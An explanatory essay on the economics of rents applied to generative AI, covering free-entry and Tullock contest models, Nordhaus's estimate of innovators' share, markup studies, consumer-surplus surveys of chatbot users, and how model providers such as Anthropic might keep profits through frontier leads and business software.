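# Who keeps the profits when generative AI becomes cheap for everyone

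## What a rent is and how competition removes it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or computer code in response to requests in ordinary language. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. For a few dollars a month, such tools provide abilities that until recently took years of training or a hired professional. Economists use the idea of rent to study who ends up with the money a scarce ability can earn once it becomes cheap for everyone. Most of what they know about rents, and how competition affects them, comes from studying fishing grounds, import licences and monopolies.

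Suppose a tutor uses a chatbot to write short houseplant guides and sells them in an online bookstore. The guides bring in $3,000 in a month. The chatbot subscription costs $20, and the work takes thirty hours, in which the tutor could have earned $600 from tutoring. So $620 is enough to keep the tutor writing guides. The other $2,380 is economic rent, meaning income above what it takes to keep a seller, worker or asset in its present use. Econlib's biography *Gordon Tullock* describes rent as what producers receive minus the least they would have accepted.

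Then a thousand other people find out and start selling similar guides. The tutor may keep the $2,380 if the newcomers cannot match something about these guides. Or the newcomers may undercut, so that a $4 guide sells for $1 and the money stays with readers as consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. Or the price may hold while everyone spends more to win the same readers, by publishing more titles, improving covers and advertising more. Economists call this last outcome rent dissipation, the loss of a rent as rivals enter and spend money and effort to win it. Whether prices fall or costs rise, the tutor ends the year earning about what tutoring pays, but readers benefit only if prices fall.

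### Free entry

In the simplest model of how competition removes a rent, let R be the money that buyers spend on houseplant guides in a month and F the monthly cost of being a seller, including the value of the seller's time. If N sellers share the money equally, each takes in R/N and is left with a rent of R/N − F. As long as that rent is above zero, another person has a reason to join. Sellers stop joining when R/N has fallen to F, which happens at N = R/F. A market has free entry when anyone can join at a known cost and sellers keep arriving until the last one only breaks even.

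Suppose total revenue R is $1 million a month and each seller's monthly cost F is $2,000, roughly what a part-time human author's labour might cost. The market holds 500 sellers, each taking in $2,000 and spending $2,000. If a chatbot cuts F to $20, those 500 sellers each clear $1,980 a month at first. As more sellers enter, that profit shrinks. With 5,000 sellers, each clears $180. With 50,000, each takes in $20, spends $20 and earns no rent. Total costs are then $1 million a month, the same as before the chatbot, because there are a hundred times as many sellers and each spends a hundredth as much.

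The early sellers earn the $1,980 a month until competitors arrive. This temporary extra profit, which an innovator earns before others catch up, is called a Schumpeterian rent, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Its size depends on how quickly competitors enter, which the arithmetic above does not include.

The example assumes equal shares for simplicity. If 500 of the 50,000 sellers earn $2,000 each and the other 49,500 earn nothing, the average is still $20. Entry can therefore stop when the average seller breaks even, although 99% of sellers lose their money and a visible few do well.

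The assumption that R is fixed matters more. It holds for a store that pays authors from a royalty pool, where the store sets the total and divides it by share of reading, but not for a store where sellers set their own prices. Suppose the $1 million came from 250,000 copies at $4, and competition cuts the price to $1 while sales rise to 400,000 copies. Sellers now share $400,000, which is enough for 20,000 of them at $20 each. The readers who used to pay $4 save $750,000 a month in total, and the new readers also gain something. When prices can fall, cheap entry shifts most of the rent to buyers.

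### Tullock's contest

In the example so far, every seller pays the same F. Real sellers choose how much to spend, and those who spend more usually take more of the money. In 1980 the American economist Gordon Tullock modelled this rivalry as a lottery in which no rival gets its spending back, and each rival's chance of winning a prize V equals its share of total spending.

Corchón, in *The theory of contests* (2007), a survey of the field, gives the derivation. Say the other rivals together spend S, and one rival spends x. That rival expects to gain Vx/(x + S) − x. Spending another dollar pays until it adds exactly one dollar to the expected prize, which happens when VS/(x + S)² = 1. If all n rivals are alike, S equals (n − 1)x, and the condition gives x = V(n − 1)/n². Together the rivals spend V(n − 1)/n, and each can expect a profit of V/n². For a prize of $1 million:

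| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each expects to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 5 | $160,000 | $800,000 | $40,000 |
| 10 | $90,000 | $900,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 | $9,900 | $990,000 | $100 |

Two rivals together spend half the value of the prize competing for it, and ten spend 90%. Profit per rival falls with the square of the number of rivals, so a contest can suddenly stop being worth entering. Cornes and Hartley (2002) point out in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* that the same formula covers a prize that the contestants share, with x/(x + S) as each contestant's share of the money instead of the chance of winning all of it. A royalty pool that pays by share of reading is close to this, if reading follows spending.

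In Corchón's model, people choose between entering the contest and doing ordinary work that pays a known amount. In Tullock's case, they enter until each contestant's expected profit, V/n², has fallen to that amount. If ordinary work pays $2,000, a $1 million prize attracts 22 contestants, who spend about $955,000 between them and give up $44,000 in other earnings. If it pays $20, the prize attracts 223, who spend about $996,000 and give up $4,500. In both cases, spending and lost earnings add up to nearly the whole prize. A hundredfold fall in the cost of entering attracts only ten times as many contestants here, because each of them also spends heavily to compete.

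These results rest on strong assumptions. The rivals are identical, know how many others there are, care only about average returns, and value the prize equally. A rival that doubles its spending also doubles its weight in the draw. Corchón, and Cornes and Hartley, relax these assumptions one at a time, and in several cases the rivals together spend less than the prize is worth.

Competitors spend less of the rent when there are few of them. They also spend less when returns to spending diminish, because if the tenth advertisement does less than the first, they stop sooner. For example, if a contestant's weight in the draw rises only with the square root of its spending, total spending never passes half the prize, however many compete. Risk aversion also tends to reduce spending. In a commercial market, inequality between rivals matters most. Suppose one of two contestants gets nine times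 as much weight from each dollar. By Cornes and Hartley's formula, both spend $90,000 of a $1 million prize. The stronger wins nine times in ten and expects to clear $810,000, while the weaker expects to clear $10,000, so most of the rent survives.

An advantage preserves a rent only while few people have it. Cornes and Hartley show that once stronger contestants are numerous, the weaker ones drop out and the strong compete the prize away among themselves. They also find that when each person's cost of entry is small, total entry costs use up almost all the rent that a contest may appear to leave because few people enter or returns diminish.

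People also spend more than the model predicts. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* reviews laboratory experiments in which contestants often spent more in total than the prize was worth. One possible reason is overconfidence. In the model of *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025), more players always enter when they overrate the effect of their own effort, and their combined spending can exceed the prize. Each player does not necessarily spend more, however, since very overconfident players may think they can win with little effort.

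In the field, by contrast, measured spending on lobbying, the activity Tullock had most in mind, tends to be tiny beside the favours at stake. Economists call this the Tullock paradox. One explanation, from *A Partially Exclusive Rent-Seeking Contest* (Leppälä 2021), is that several groups win the contest and divide the rent. So the formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect (more rivals leave less of the rent) than to its size.

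### From fishing grounds to import licences

The idea that open access destroys a rent took its modern form in the study of fisheries. In 1951 the Canadian economist Scott Gordon surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island and found that landings had not grown for years, although the number of traps and fishermen had risen substantially. He attributed this to the fact that nobody owned the fishing ground. A newcomer joins if the average catch per boat covers the cost of a boat, ignoring the fact that one more boat reduces everyone else's catch. Boats keep coming until the average catch only just covers that cost. Gordon (1954) therefore concluded in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* that the resources of the sea "yield no economic rent", because the cost of too many boats uses up the value of the fish.

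Tullock applied this idea to privileges that governments grant. Earlier economists had measured the harm of a monopoly by the sales that its high price prevented, and they found little harm. According to Econlib, the usual estimate for the United States in the 1950s was about 0.1% of national product. They treated the extra money that customers paid as a mere transfer to the monopolist. In *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967), Tullock objected that people spend real resources to get such transfers and to prevent them. Theft, for example, transfers property, but it also uses up the thief's time and leads householders to spend money on locks.

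Anne Krueger named this behaviour rent seeking in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974). She described governments that rationed imports by licence and divided the licences for consumer goods among wholesalers in proportion to their applications. Because anyone could become a wholesaler, many firms entered, each earning an ordinary return, and together they handled imports that fewer, larger firms could have handled more cheaply. The same mechanism operates in the bookstore, with a royalty pool in place of the licences and authors in place of the wholesalers. Krueger estimated that rents of all kinds equalled 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, and that rents from import licences alone equalled about 15% of Turkey's national product in 1968.

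*The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner, 1974) assumes that firms compete to become monopolists until the expected profit from doing so is zero, and that the cost of obtaining a monopoly does not rise with the number of firms trying. Under these assumptions, firms spend the whole monopoly profit on obtaining the monopoly, so company accounts may not show the rent. If a firm spends $10 million to win a monopoly worth $1 million a year for ten years, and writes the spending off over that time, its books show no unusual profit.

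Some contest spending is useful. Corchón separates contests that produce nothing, such as a fight over a licence, from those in which the effort itself has value, such as a research prize. Selling books falls between the two, because spending to make a guide more accurate benefits readers, while spending to push it above an equally good guide mostly does not.

### Too many sellers

Markets can attract more sellers than is best for society, even when every seller is productive. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, traced this to business stealing. A new seller earns revenue both from customers who would not otherwise have bought and from customers who would have bought from another seller. It counts all of this revenue when deciding whether to enter, but only the additional purchases are a gain to society, which still bears the full cost of setting up the business.

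They compared the number of firms that enter freely with the number chosen by a planner who can limit entry but cannot set prices. In their example, firms sell identical products, demand is a straight line, and each firm chooses its output given the output of the others. If n firms enter freely and m would be ideal, then (n + 1)² = (m + 1)³, so seven firms enter when three would be ideal, and twenty-six enter when eight would be. The loss is smaller than the number of extra firms suggests, at 7.8% of the market's potential value in the first case and 3.8% in the second. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, later extended the result to some industries in which unit costs fall with scale.

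In the chatbot case, set-up costs approach zero, and Mankiw and Whinston show that the loss from free entry then depends on how prices behave. If entry drives the price down towards the cost of production, the number of excess firms may become enormous, but the loss to society shrinks to nothing because each extra firm costs next to nothing. If the firms instead hold the price at the monopoly level, as a cartel would, newcomers add no output and only divide the same sales among more firms. Set-up costs then absorb all the profit, and the loss from free entry approaches 50% of the market's potential value. A bookstore with free pricing resembles the first case, while one that pays from a fixed pool is more like the cartel, because an extra author cannot bid the price down and can only take readers from other authors.

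Variety has the opposite effect. When products differ, free entry may even bring too few sellers, because readers value the added choice by more than a newcomer can charge for it. A first guide to some rare orchid may add a good deal, while the four-hundredth general guide to houseplants adds almost nothing. Which effect is larger has to be measured. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* compared 135 American metropolitan markets to estimate how total listening and advertising revenue changed with the number of stations. If listening hardly grows as stations multiply, the new stations are mostly taking listeners from the old ones. The same test would work on books, using total readership and the number of titles.

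### What lets a rent survive

N rises to R/F only if nothing stops it, and in most industries something does. The most obvious obstacle is a scarce input, which every seller needs and nobody can quickly make more of. Sellers bid up its price until they only break even, and the rent passes to the input's owner.

Sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover by leaving, can deter a newcomer that expects prices to fall once it enters. In Mankiw and Whinston's extreme case, two firms selling the same product would cut prices until neither recovered its set-up cost. Expecting this, no second firm enters, and the first keeps charging a monopoly price. By Posner's argument, though, the race to be first may have cost that firm as much as its position is worth.

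Switching costs protect a seller whose customers would lose time or data, or have to change their habits, if they left. Sources disagree about how high these costs are for AI. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* (2026) that a company can send its requests to a different AI model by changing a setting. But according to R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, business customers who build on these models complain of high switching costs. Both may be right if redirecting requests is easy but redoing tests, changing staff habits and adapting the surrounding software are not.

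Differentiation gives a seller customers who want its product in particular; the tutor's best hope is readers who trust the tutor's name. Control over which products shoppers see matters more as the number of products grows. A shopper with 50,000 guides to choose from may look at ten, and whoever decides which ten can charge sellers for a place among them, through advertising fees or a larger commission. Finally, a firm may already own complementary assets, the other things needed to make money from an innovation, such as customers or data.

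Without any of these, total spending by competitors for a fixed prize rises until little profit remains. Bitcoin mining, where computers compete for a reward set by software, is about as close to this textbook contest as a real business gets.

### The layers of the AI business

Several businesses help produce the tutor's guide before a reader pays for it. Nvidia designs most of the processors that AI runs on, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the memory. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google put the chips in data centres and rent them out. Model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models on this hardware and sell access to them. Training happens before a model is released. Inference means running the trained model to answer a request, and it costs money every time.

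Providers bill by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 30,000-word guide comes to roughly 40,000 tokens. At the 2026 prices that Garicano and Saa-Requejo quote, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25 per million tokens of output and the Chinese MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15. Writing the guide once would cost $1 with Claude and about five cents with MiniMax. MiniMax M2.5 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. A provider cannot charge much more than the cost of running it, because a customer can take the same model to another host.

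The people and firms that make things with the models are the next layer up, followed by the platforms that control sellers' access to buyers, and then the buyers.

| Layer | What it sells | Who might keep the rent there |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, memory and cloud | Processors and rented computing | Chip and cloud companies |
| Models | Tokens | Model providers |
| Books, images, software and services made with AI | Finished work | Early adopters |
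| Stores and streaming services | Access to buyers | Platforms |
| Readers, listeners and client firms | Nothing; they buy | Users, through lower prices and better products |

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect the layers above and below the model providers to do best. They place the providers between customers who can switch immediately and suppliers who each dominate their own layer. The argument that users will gain most predates AI and rests partly on the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators have kept little of the value they create.

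The sixth candidate is the course seller, who is outside the stack. Once the tutor's income becomes known, some people will find it easier to sell a course on writing houseplant guides than to write the guides. Their customers are newcomers, who pay when they join, whether or not their own guides ever break even.

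## The view that users keep most of the gain

People who expect users to keep most of the gain reason from earlier inventions. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something earns extra profit for a few years, until rivals catch up and the price falls with the cost. Buyers then keep the saving for good. On this view, generative AI will follow the same pattern. A tutor who writes houseplant guides with a chatbot already gets far more value from it than the $20 a month it costs, and once enough other people write such guides with it, the tutor's readers will gain too.

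Jerry Neumann made this case in the magazine Colossus in 2025 by comparing AI with container shipping. Malcom McLean's company launched the first container ship in 1956. Containers cut the cost of loading and let ships spend less time in port. Around 1965, when containers began to look viable, every large shipping line entered the business. For years they had more capacity than cargo, and a rate war reduced their profits. Apart from McLean, who sold his company in 1969, and one of his investors, Neumann finds hardly anyone who got rich from containers. Firms that used containers to ship their goods, such as IKEA and Walmart, did much better.

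By contrast, IBM and the other established computer makers ignored personal computers for years, which gave Apple and other start-ups time to grow. Neumann thinks AI is more like containers because it surprised nobody, and the large technology companies began competing over it at once.

In this argument, "users" can mean firms as well as households. IKEA and Walmart, for example, grew rich by using container shipping. A firm that makes good use of a cheap input may keep part of the gain until its rivals do the same.

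### Nordhaus's model

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) looked beyond a single industry like containers and tried to measure how much of the gain from innovation innovators keep across nearly the whole American economy. His model starts with a product that costs $100 to make and sells for $100 because competition has removed any profit. One firm then finds a way to make it for $90. If nobody could copy the method, the firm could go on charging almost $100 and keep almost all of the $10 saving. Usually others can copy some of it, so the innovator keeps only a share of the saving at first, which Nordhaus calls α. If α is 7%, the price falls to $90.70, so the innovator keeps 70 cents and buyers save $9.30.

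The innovator's share then shrinks as patents expire, rivals imitate the method or invent around it, and better products arrive. Nordhaus assumes a steady rate of decline λ, so after θ years the innovator keeps αe^(−λθ) of the original saving. If λ is 20% a year, the 70 cents falls to 57 cents after one year, 26 cents after five and 9 cents after ten.

A real industry has a stream of innovations of different ages. Let h be the yearly rate of productivity growth, which is also the rate at which costs fall, and let μ be the industry's profit margin as a share of cost. Three things change μ each year:

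- New innovations add αh.
- The fading of old ones takes away λμ.
- Falling costs add hμ, because the same number of cents becomes a larger percentage of a smaller cost.

The margin settles where the additions equal the loss, so αh + hμ = λμ, which gives μ = αh/(λ − h).

With α at 7%, λ at 20% and productivity growing 1% a year, the margin is 0.37%, or 37 cents on every $100 of cost. If productivity grows 2% a year, it is 0.78%. The margin is much larger in industries that improve quickly. At 15% a year, a rate that Nordhaus supposes for computers, software and communications in the late 1990s, the same α and λ give a margin of 21%, because new savings arrive almost as fast as the profits from old ones fade. Sellers in such an industry can earn good margins even though buyers keep most of every saving. If costs fall by more than 20% a year, the formula gives no steady margin.

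### From 7% to 2.2%

To estimate α, Nordhaus used US government figures for all business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He compared the profit margin, measured as the income of property owners divided by total costs, with productivity growth. Margins were higher when productivity grew faster. He calculated α from the strength of that relationship and an assumed λ of 20%. He did this in eight ways, for example with yearly figures and with ten-year averages, and got values between 5.9% and 10.4%. His central figure is 7%.

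That is only the innovator's share in the first year. To calculate the share over an innovation's whole life, Nordhaus assumed that the economy grows by 3% a year and that a dollar of profit next year is worth 10% less than a dollar now. A permanent saving that starts at $1 a year and grows with the economy is then worth 1/(0.10 − 0.03), or about $14.30 today. The innovator's part starts at 7 cents and also shrinks by 20% a year, so it is worth 0.07/(0.20 + 0.10 − 0.03), or about 26 cents, which is 1.8% of the total.

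Nordhaus reports 2.2% but gives no formula for this step. The calculation above gives 2.2% if α is 8.3%, the average of his eight estimates, so he may have used that average. His results range from 1.3% to 3.3%. Even at 3.3%, buyers receive at least $96 of every $100 that an innovation is worth.

Nordhaus applied the result to the technology shares of the late 1990s. If computers, software and communications made up 5% of a $10 trillion economy and their productivity grew by 15% a year, they would add about $75 billion of new gains each year. Their shares rose by nearly $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000, which would make sense only if the companies could keep at least half of those gains. If they kept 7%, the rise should have been about $410 billion. In a revised version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus blamed the bubble on the mistake of an alchemist who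 expects to get rich by turning lead into gold, forgetting that this works only while gold stays scarce.

### How far to trust the figure

Nordhaus assumed a decay rate of 20%. When he tried to estimate the rate together with α, he got results that made no sense, including negative rates. He chose 20% because it fitted how owners let patents lapse. Published estimates for research spending ranged from 10% to 25%.

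The value of λ matters less than one might expect. If λ is 10%, the same data imply an average α of 3.6%, and the calculation above gives a lifetime share of 1.5%. If λ is 40%, the average α is 17% and the lifetime share is 2.6%. The effect is limited because the data put the extra profit at roughly 0.6% of output, so a slower decay requires a smaller starting share.

The time horizon matters somewhat more. Buyers get so much partly because the model assumes they benefit from the saving forever. Over the first ten years alone, the innovator's share would be about 4%.

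A bigger limitation is that Nordhaus counts only profit above a normal return for the money invested and the risk taken. A company that spent $10 billion on research and earned it back with an ordinary return would show no Schumpeterian profit, however large its sales. The 2.2% also excludes the pay of the company's engineers, which is a cost. It is therefore a poor measure of how much revenue innovators take in or how well their employees do.

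Nordhaus's method also detects only profit that rises and falls with productivity growth. If an innovator has turned an old invention into a lasting monopoly that earns the same high margin in good years and bad, his equation credits none of that margin to innovation. This could be a serious omission for an economy with a few dominant technology companies, and his data end in 2001, three years before Facebook was founded. Even within his period, the average hides large differences between industries. Nordhaus notes that drug companies seem to keep a substantial part of the value of new medicines, while farmers made little profit from very rapid productivity growth.

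### Rising markups

If innovators now keep more of the gain than they used to, profits and prices should reflect it. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) found signs of this in the accounts of publicly traded American companies. It estimated their markups, the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit. Companies do not publish that cost, so the economists inferred it from each company's sales, its direct costs and an estimate of how much extra output extra spending produces.

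They found that the average markup rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016, and that average profit rose from about 1% of sales to about 8%. The typical company's markup did not change. Markups rose sharply among companies that already had the highest ones, and those companies gained market share.

Buyers can gain even when markups rise. Suppose a product cost $100 to make in 1980 and sold for $121, and its cost then fell to $50. At a 61% markup it sells for $80.50, so buyers save $40.50, or 81% of the fall in cost. That is much less than Nordhaus's 98%, and the rise in profit, at seven cents per dollar of sales, is more than ten times the margin he credited to innovation. The two measures differ in several ways, and De Loecker and colleagues take no position on how much of the rise came from new technology and how much from weaker competition.

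Other economists doubt that the rise was so large. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment with the same title, reran the study and found that its code had dropped 27% of the available observations, which the article did not mention. Most were companies that do not report their selling and administrative costs separately. With these companies included, the average markup rose more slowly until 2008 and then jumped, reaching a level similar to the original study's by 2016. Nearly all of the increase came from finance and insurance, where the method goes wrong because it counts the interest a lender earns as sales but usually leaves out the interest it pays. By this method, the mortgage company Fannie Mae had a markup of 2,130% in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average markup rose only from just under 30% in the mid-1980s to about 35%.

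De Loecker and colleagues replied that a few small drug companies with costs but hardly any sales had distorted the new results. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole drug industry and got nearly the same answer. They say the reply had removed only the drug companies with low markups and kept those with very high ones. Benkard and colleagues are more convincing on this point. Still, as in the original study, their data show that sales have moved towards companies with high markups and that the highest markups have grown, though the second finding is weaker than in the original.

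Baker and Scott Morton still argue that market power has grown, because studies using quite different methods point the same way. Miller, in *Rising Market Power*, prefers studies of single industries, which use more detail about customers and costs and so better explain why prices change. Average markups don't show whether AI model providers will join the small group of companies with very high markups or the much larger group whose markups have hardly moved.

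### Why AI customers might keep the surplus

Garicano and Saa-Requejo think customers can switch models so easily that competition among providers will stay intense. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, and Booking.com and Uber become more useful as more people join, but requests to a language model create no such tie. A company that adapts a model to its own work keeps the data it used to do so.

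They also think open-weight models limit what the leading providers can charge. If those providers all raised their prices, many customers could move to a slightly less capable and much cheaper model. A bank might be willing to pay a million dollars a year rather than lose AI altogether, but as long as several providers offer something similar, it will pay far less and keep the difference.

The providers then have to spend much of what they earn on staying ahead. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare them with the British company EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. By 1980 EMI needed rescuing because it had put all its scanner revenue into keeping its lead. If an AI company stopped training new models and just collected its profits, its rivals would soon catch up. This resembles Tullock's contest, in which rivals use up the value of a prize by spending to win it, but much of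 the AI companies' spending makes the product better, so users gain from it.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo see one way providers could keep more of the gain. Google pulled ahead of Microsoft in search because more searches produced better results, which attracted more searches, and AI models might improve with use in the same way. Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt this will happen in most business uses, because the most valuable data sit on customers' own servers and contracts usually forbid providers to train on them. But they accept that it might happen in coding, and that a model able to improve itself would be the extreme case. If one provider pulled far ahead, open-weight models would no longer be close enough to hold its prices down, and the main reason to expect users to keep most of the gain would no longer hold.

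Most of the customers they have in mind are companies. They expect organisations that rebuild their work around AI to gain the most. Whether those gains reach households depends on how hard the organisations compete with one another.

Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) carried out the kind of study Miller recommends for households' own subscriptions. In *Competition in Generative AI*, they used the card payments of 174 million American consumers to estimate how people choose among AI services. Subscribers were very sensitive to price and cared much less about which provider they used than about having AI at all. At the major providers, between 20% and 45% of customers were still subscribing a year later. The estimates imply that consumers can keep a large share of the surplus unless one provider's models become much better than the others'. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's argument also depends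 on no provider gaining such a lead.

### What Americans say chatbots are worth to them

Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so sales figures leave out most of what users gain. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, tried to measure the gain directly. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 American adults who use AI tools whether they would give up all such tools for one month in return for a sum of money. They asked each person about only one amount, which a computer picked at random from seven between $1 and $500.

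The share of people who refuse to give up a month's access falls as the sum offered rises. Plotting that share against the sum gives a demand curve, and the area under it, $124.50, is the average value of a month's access. The economists multiplied this by 115 million American users and by twelve months to get a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. They compare this with a July 2025 forecast that consumers worldwide would spend $14.2 billion on these tools that year.

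However, half of users would have given up their chatbots for a month for about $11. Using that median instead of the average would make the total $16 billion. The blogger stevenc81 argues in *What AI is actually worth* that a small number of enthusiasts have pulled up the average, and that the $172 billion estimate is five to ten times too high.

The total value should be calculated from the average, not the median. If nine people value something at $10 and a tenth values it at $500, the total is $590, but multiplying the median by ten would give $100. The objection does show how much the average depends on a few answers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12% of people refused even $500, and these people contribute about $60 to the average of $124.50. Some of them may be programmers who could hardly do their jobs without AI, in which case part of the value belongs to their employers.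 Others may not have taken an imaginary offer seriously. Researchers cannot tell these groups apart from yes-or-no answers. The average could also be too low, because the calculation counts everyone who refused $500 as valuing access at exactly $500.

People also tend to demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Stevenc81 cites a review of many such studies in which people demanded, on average, about seven times what they would pay. Dividing by seven would reduce the total to about $25 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had already argued that compensation is the right measure for something people already have. Economic theory supports them, but it does not explain why the gap is so wide.

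Another of the blogger's objections is weaker. He asks why about 94% of ChatGPT's weekly users don't pay $20 a month if chatbots are really worth $124. They can use it free, so a subscription buys only the difference between the free and paid versions, while the survey question was about losing both.

Card data also suggest that the survey, which recruited people through an online panel, reached too many keen users. A quarter of the people in the survey had a paid subscription, some of them through work. The economists estimate that 56% of American adults under 65 use AI, so about 14% of those adults should have a subscription. Egan and colleagues found that 2.9% of consumers were paying in April 2026. Employers' subscriptions must explain part of the gap, but it seems too wide for them to explain all of it. Regular users in the survey typically valued chatbots at $37 a month more than infrequent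 users did, so having too many of them would make the total too high.

Even the low estimates of consumer surplus exceed what households pay for AI. The blogger Stevenc81 puts American consumers' spending on AI subscriptions in 2025 at about $12 billion, and Egan and colleagues' figures imply much less. If the surplus is $25 billion and spending is $12 billion, consumers keep about two-thirds of the combined value, and some of the $12 billion covers the cost of running the services. Stevenc81 concludes instead that AI companies already capture more than consumers do, by adding the $37 billion that American businesses spent on AI in 2025. But those businesses also benefited from what they bought, and a survey of people's own chatbot use leaves out most of that benefit.

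## The view that model providers keep the profits

People who expect model providers to keep the profits accept that any particular AI model soon becomes cheap because rivals catch up with it. But they point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep releasing better models, and customers who need the best one available have to pay what its maker charges. Some also expect providers to use their lead to sell business software that customers will find hard to leave.

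### Charging for the newest model

How much extra customers will pay for a better model depends on what the difference in quality is worth to them. Suppose a programming job takes a million tokens of output. At the 2026 prices that Garicano and Saa-Requejo quote, the job costs $25 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.15 with MiniMax M2.5. If a failed job takes up three hours of a programmer's time at $100 an hour, Claude is the better buy as long as it fails on at least eight fewer jobs in every hundred, so a modest lead in reliability can support a price about twenty times as high.

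The premium the company will pay for Claude depends only on the gap between the two models. If the cheaper model improves until it fails on two more jobs per hundred than Claude, the company will pay at most $6 extra, however good Claude has become. So a provider has to keep renewing its lead. If it does, it can go on collecting the premium even though the profit on each model fades, as in Nordhaus's fast-improving industries.

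According to Narayanan and Kapur in *Up the Stack*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects the market to split in two. Customers with the most demanding work would pay a large premium for products that run on the leading models, and everyone else would make do with open models.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A model provider's lead could become more valuable if AI takes over much of the work of improving AI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, describes this automation as the core of Anthropic's business plan. Anthropic calls it "closing the loop" and warns investors that it will lose to its rivals without it.

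Anthropic amended its prospectus on 2 November 2026 to add that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports that, under this definition, AI must speed up progress until one year brings as much as two years did at the pace of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic has not concluded that any existing model meets it.

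Faster research would not by itself lengthen the leader's head start. If each company's rate of progress depends only on how good its current model is, a company six months behind will follow the same path six months later and stay six months behind. But if models improve twice as fast, a six-month lag creates as large a gap in quality as a one-year lag did before, and customers may pay more for the leading model.

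The lag can grow only if the leader has something that the follower will not have when it reaches the same point, such as more computing power. The lag shrinks if the follower can learn from what the leader has already done.

Narayanan and Kapur think it highly implausible that self-improving AI will put one company so far ahead that ordinary competition stops mattering. Anthropic's definition requires only a doubling of the pace, which would be a much smaller change than that. Anthropic's warning also only makes sense if its rivals are trying to build self-improving AI too. If several companies succeed at about the same time, competition will probably eliminate their gains, as it does among strong contestants in Cornes and Hartley's model once there are enough of them.

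### From tokens to business software

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Kapur, a visiting fellow there, doubt that a lead over competitors is enough to keep the profits. When several firms sell the same thing at similar cost, they undercut one another until the price covers only the cost of producing one more unit, as in Mankiw and Whinston's extreme case. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because even two or three sellers can be enough to remove all the profit.

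Few real markets fit the theory well, but Narayanan and Kapur think the market for model access comes close. At least three companies have stayed at the frontier with models that perform similarly, and customers can compare them using hundreds of public tests. The companies spend similar amounts on training, any of them can serve the whole world, and software that redirects requests makes it easy for customers to switch. If the companies charged only what it costs to produce one more token, they would have nothing left to pay for training.

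To illustrate the problem, they assume that the industry earns a net margin of 5% and must recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment in five years, which would require $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year. That estimate is far too high because companies normally calculate net margin after writing off the cost of data centres and equipment, so this counts that cost twice.

Sellers of business software have avoided this kind of competition. Narayanan and Kapur find that they have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades. Another copy costs almost nothing to produce, the product stays useful for years, and customers find it hard to replace. Narayanan and Kapur therefore expect model providers to make their lasting profits from products built on the models.

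An insurer that pays for tokens to summarise claims can send the same requests to another provider tomorrow. Switching is harder if the provider sells the insurer an assistant that stores its documents, remembers earlier cases, and carries out each step of handling a claim as staff have taught it. The insurer could still replace the underlying model, but it would have to rebuild everything around it.

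Narayanan and Kapur see AI "digital workers" as the most profitable and most speculative version of this. They suggest that Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, may be the first such product from a major AI company. A digital worker in every team would pick up knowledge that nobody has written down, and the company might be unable to do without it. The provider could then charge in proportion to wages, which total far more than companies spend on software.

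Customers may also stay for less technical reasons. Some sign contracts that reward them for committing to spend a certain amount. Their staff learn one company's tools and may forget how to do the work unaided. People can also grow attached to a model's manner, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users protested at losing it. Buyers of writing or advice struggle to judge its quality even afterwards, so they tend to rely on a name they trust, as they do with lawyers.

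A provider with customers in this position could charge for results, such as a fee for each complaint its software resolves. Narayanan and Kapur don't expect this soon, because providers cannot yet measure results well enough. Customers could pack several problems into one complaint, and the provider could close complaints without solving them.

The strategy of tying customers to an AI provider also faces obstacles. Much of the data that would tie them is stored in systems from other companies, such as Salesforce and SAP. Before signing, large customers can insist on the right to move their data. OpenAI's attempt to build a marketplace around ChatGPT, the GPT Store, did not succeed. Microsoft and Google already sell software to most large firms and can add AI to it at no visible extra charge. Customers could therefore end up tied to AI software, with the profits going to companies other than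 OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What Anthropic earns and owes

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Adjusted operating income was $1.62 billion, or 10% of revenue. This is what remains after the costs of running the business, including training new models but excluding the cost of shares given to staff and some other charges.

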